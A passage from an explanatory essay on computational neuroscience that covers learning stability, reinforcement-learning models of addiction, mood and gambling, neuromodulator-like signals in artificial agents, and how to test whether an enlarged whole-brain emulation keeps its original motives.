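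### When learning outruns its brakes

The networks described so far have fixed connections, but a brain's connections change as it learns. In Hebbian learning, named after the psychologist Donald Hebb, neurons that are active together strengthen their connections. The stronger connections make those neurons active together more often, which strengthens the connections again.

Homeostatic plasticity counteracts this. When a neuron has been too active for a while, it may weaken all its inputs, or change its learning rule so that further activity weakens connections instead of strengthening them. When it has been too quiet, it does the reverse. Optimists about gradual enlargement hope that adjustments like these will restore a brain's slack after each step.

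The difficulty is that Hebbian changes can take place within seconds or minutes, while most measured forms of homeostatic plasticity take hours or days. Zenke, Gerstner and Ganguli (2017), in *The temporal paradox of Hebbian learning and homeostatic plasticity*, compare this problem to balancing a pole on a moving cart. In their simulation, a controller that averaged its observations over about 10 milliseconds kept the pole upright. At 200 milliseconds the pole swung back and forth, and at 300 milliseconds the controller could no longer balance it.

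They found the same problem in a simulated network of 25,000 neurons. One version had a learning rule that adjusted over 3 minutes, and another rescaled its connections over an hour. In both, activity ran out of control 10 to 20 seconds after learning began. An hour-long process completes only about half a per cent of its correction in 20 seconds.

Rescaling that is too fast overshoots and causes its own swings, so speeding up the correction isn't a complete answer. In *Hebbian plasticity requires compensatory processes on multiple timescales*, Zenke and Gerstner (2017) conclude that existing models of learning can't stay stable with realistically slow homeostasis unless they include some other form of control.

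Since real brains do stay stable, something is missing from the models. Learning may be slower in a living brain than in the tissue slices where researchers usually measure it. Zenke and colleagues think this could be true of some parts of the cortex but probably not of the hippocampus, which has to record an event as it happens. Alternatively, brains may have fast stabilising processes that nobody has yet identified. In one simulation, adding two fast processes at the synapses and a slow adjustment of inhibition allowed a network to store three separate memories without running out of control.

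Neuromodulators may be among the missing stabilisers. Dopamine can act quickly, and it affects whether a connection changes and whether the change lasts. If dopamine helps keep learning under control, raising it could make the copy's cortex less stable as well as change what she wants.

This doesn't rule out gradual enlargement, because processes that take days are fast enough to respond to a cortex that grows over several years. But the unknown fast processes would also have to work in the larger cortex, and engineers can't check that until they identify them.

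Stable motives require stable activity, since nobody can pursue a plan during a major seizure, but even perfect control of activity wouldn't guarantee them. In the example of the edited video calls, the copy stopped caring whether her sister was really happy, although the total strength of the connections behind her warm feeling stayed at 1. A process that only keeps that total constant would have had nothing to correct.

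### An error that learning can't cancel

Models of addiction deal with motives more directly. In *Addiction as a Computational Process Gone Awry* (2004), the neuroscientist A. David Redish started from the reward prediction error, which ordinarily shrinks to zero as an animal learns what to expect. He proposed that drugs such as cocaine produce a surge of dopamine, D, that no amount of learning can cancel. If no further reward follows, the error is

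δ = the larger of (r − V + D) and D

where r is the reward and V is the predicted value. Suppose a meal and a drug both give a reward of 10, the drug's D is 4, and each update moves the value by half the error. Both values start at 0.

| Update | Error for the meal | Value of the meal | Error for the drug | Value of the drug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 5 | 14 | 7 |
| 2 | 5 | 7.5 | 7 | 10.5 |
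| 3 | 2.5 | 8.75 | 4 | 12.5 |

The meal's value levels off at 10. The drug's error cannot fall below 4, so its value rises by 2 with every further dose. After another hundred doses, the drug's value would be 212.5.

In the earlier example of a constant bias, the copy overvalued the juice by a fixed amount, whereas here the drug's value grows endlessly. This growth depends on the strong assumption that the error can't fall below D, so disappointment can never cancel the drug's signal. Without that rule, the drug's value would settle at 14. An engineer who raised the copy's dopamine in a way that still let errors reach zero would avoid the endless growth.

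Redish used a much smaller surge in his own simulations, with a reward of 1 and a D of 0.025, so that addiction developed slowly. The simulated agent came to choose the drug over larger rewards, and as costs rose, its use of the drug fell only about half as steeply as its use of natural rewards. He thought it "highly unlikely" that values in a real brain grow without limit. In another version, each dose made dopamine 1 per cent less effective, which kept the values finite but led to similar behaviour.

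### The predictions that failed in rats

Redish's model predicts that a drug reward prevents an effect called blocking. Normally, if a rat has learned that a light predicts food and a tone is then added to the light, the rat learns little about the tone. The light already predicts the food, so there is no error to learn from. With a drug, the model's prediction error never reaches zero, so the rat should learn about the tone too.

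In 2007 Leigh Panlilio and colleagues tested this and found that blocking also occurred with a drug. In 2010 Katherine Marks and colleagues trained rats to press two levers for equal doses of cocaine, then removed one lever and reduced the dose from the other. The model predicts that the remaining lever should keep gaining value with every dose, however small, but the results didn't fit this prediction either.

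Redish (2021), in *Addiction from a Computational Perspective*, reports both failures but also describes a partial defense of the model. Most animals that take drugs in experiments never lose control of their use, so the model might apply only to the minority that do. *The Absence of blocking in nicotine high-responders* (Jaffe et al., 2014) tested 134 rats for blocking. The rats showed blocking when the reward was food. When it was nicotine, according to Redish, most rats still showed blocking, but those that responded most strongly to the drug did not. That result is encouraging for the model, but researchers looked for the exceptional group only after the original prediction had failed.

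Neuroscience News' *How Cocaine Rewires Brain's Reward System* describes a study in which people with cocaine addiction had weaker prediction-error signals than other people, mainly because their brains responded less to the rewards they received. This seems to conflict with a theory of excessive error signals, although years of cocaine use might weaken signals that were once too strong.

Rats also don't always prefer the reward that releases more dopamine. In *Intense Sweetness Surpasses Cocaine Reward* (2007), they chose saccharin over cocaine, even though cocaine raises dopamine in the ventral striatum much more. Yet rats will press a lever more times for cocaine than for saccharin when only one of the two is available. Redish suggests that habit controls the lever pressing and deliberate planning controls the choice, and that the two systems value cocaine differently. Engineers testing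 the copy's goals could therefore get opposite results depending on whether they measured how hard she worked for something or what she chose when she had an alternative.

*Imbalanced Decision Hierarchy in Addicts Emerging from Drug-Hijacked Dopamine Spiraling Circuit* (2013) builds a similar division into a model. Its upper levels choose broad courses of action, and its lower levels control detailed habits. Early on, the upper levels control drug use, so punishment can stop it. After long use, the lower levels overvalue the drug, and punishment has less effect. The model also allows blocking, which Redish's original model did not.

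A lasting error can arise even without a drug. *Rigid reduced successor representation as a potential mechanism for addiction* (2021) simulates an agent that uses a simplified summary of its situation, based on its past behaviour, and never updates it. The simplified values can't match the true ones, so the agent gets a large positive error every time it reaches the goal. This has been shown only in a simulation, but engineers who simplified part of the copy to save computing power and then froze that part might create the same fault without changing her dopamine.

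### Mania, gambling and lost drive

Researchers have applied reinforcement-learning models to almost every psychiatric disorder, according to lecture slides from the University of Edinburgh. Eran Eldar and Yael Niv's 2015 model of unstable mood is especially relevant to the copy. In their account, good surprises improve mood, and a good mood makes later rewards seem larger:

perceived reward = actual reward × fᵐ

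Here m is mood, from −1 to 1, and f is how strongly mood colours perception. Suppose f is 2 and a run of luck has raised a person's m to 0.5. A reward of 10 now feels like 14, which is another good surprise, so her good mood continues. Eventually she comes to expect 14. The surprises stop, her mood returns to normal and a reward of 10 feels like 10 again, which disappoints her. If m falls to −0.5, the same reward feels like 7. Her mood can keep swinging even though the actual rewards haven't changed.

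Eldar and Niv tested the idea with volunteers who played slot machines before and after a prize draw. Among people who reported unstable moods, winning the draw made them value the machines they played afterwards more highly, and losing had the opposite effect. The experiment concerned small shifts in mood, so it doesn't show that the same loop causes mania. But if the loop does cause mania, larger prediction errors would produce larger mood swings, and engineers who doubled the copy's errors might destabilize her moods as well as speed up her learning.

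In another model, published in 2007, Redish and colleagues simulated gamblers who had to work out both what kind of situation they were in and what it was worth. A win raised the situation's value, but after a loss a gambler could decide that it had been in a different situation all along, in which case the loss did little to reduce the value of gambling. The background level of dopamine controlled how readily the gamblers reclassified situations.

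The closest models of lost drive also come from addiction research. Dezfouli and colleagues (2009) extended Redish's model by assuming that long drug use raises the level of reward a person needs before anything seems worthwhile. If that level rises from 2 to 6, an ordinary pleasure worth 5 goes from 3 above it to 1 below. In a related model of nicotine addiction by Boris Gutkin and colleagues, a lower background level of dopamine makes it harder to learn about anything unconnected with the drug.

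All these models leave out most of a person's life. A simulated gambler, for example, has no sister who might notice the missing savings and can do nothing except gamble. *Rethinking computational models of addiction* (Manu, 2025) calls for models that take more account of context and psychology.

### Artificial agents with adjustable chemistry

Engineers can also give artificial agents signals that work somewhat like neuromodulators. In 2002 the neuroscientist Kenji Doya proposed that four neuromodulators in the brain each correspond to one part of a learning program. In his proposal, dopamine carries the prediction error, serotonin controls how much future rewards count, noradrenaline controls how randomly the agent chooses, and acetylcholine controls how fast it learns.

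Altering such a setting could change an agent's apparent goals. Suppose an agent can have 5 units of reward now or 10 units after ten steps. If each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by 0.95, the later reward is worth 10 × 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 6.0, and the agent waits. If the multiplier falls to 0.9, the later reward is worth about 3.5, and the agent takes the 5 units now. It values each unit of reward as much as before, but an observer might think it had abandoned its long-term goal.

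In 2025 Jie Mei and colleagues argued that assigning one job to each neuromodulator is too simple, because several of them affect the same task and influence one another. They gave an artificial network one signal modelled on dopamine's role in reward and another modelled on noradrenaline's role in flexible thinking. The signals improved its performance on a task that required it to respond to some cues and hold back for others.

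The aim of this work is better learning, so success means doing well at a task that the agent's programmers chose. It would be more informative to turn the signals up until the agent failed, and then see whether it had lost its ability or begun to pursue something else. Even that result would be narrow, because these agents have no friendships, shame or plans for old age, and no simulation yet has humanlike motives.

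### Testing a simplified emulation

Every brain emulation will leave something out, so its makers need a way to check whether the omission matters. Linssen and Koene (2025), who both work for the Carboncopies Foundation, propose two groups of tests in *Functional Tests Guide Complex "Fidelity" Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*. They assume that emulation will succeed, and they report no experimental results.

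The first group of tests compares the networks' activity, including how often and how regularly neurons fire and how closely their activity matches. These tests can reveal errors caused by the software. For example, a simulation advances in small time steps, and steps that are too long make neurons fire together when they shouldn't. Halving the step length reduces the error but roughly doubles the computing required. Engineers can run the same emulation with several settings to see when the results stop changing.

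The second group compares the emulation's behaviour with the original person's. It includes tests of memory, language, planning, movement and social understanding, and questions about personal memories. The aim is a match rather than a high score, so if the nurse had dyslexia, a faithful copy should have it too.

Linssen and Koene consider even a comprehensive set of tests necessary but not sufficient. Most of their example tests measure abilities, and a patient whose medicine had made him a compulsive gambler might pass nearly all of them. They also warn that cheap, low-fidelity emulations might cause mental disorders that don't occur in nature, and tests designed for known illnesses could miss those.

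Engineers would need to change the tests before using them on the enlarged copy. She should do much better than the nurse on many of the ability tests, so a mismatch there would be no cause for alarm. The copy's choices about her sister, work and money would be more informative, especially if the engineers had recorded how much the nurse's choices varied from month to month.

Linssen and Koene expect that a person's needs, desires and goals may change simply because she no longer has a biological body, so they suggest testing an emulation immediately after its creation. This would help separate copying errors from later changes, but it would not detect a motive that drifted over several years. The engineers could repeat the tests each year on both the altered copy and an emulation with ordinary cortex, dopamine and sleep. If both lost interest in the sister at the same rate, the cause would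 more likely be life as software than the larger cortex.
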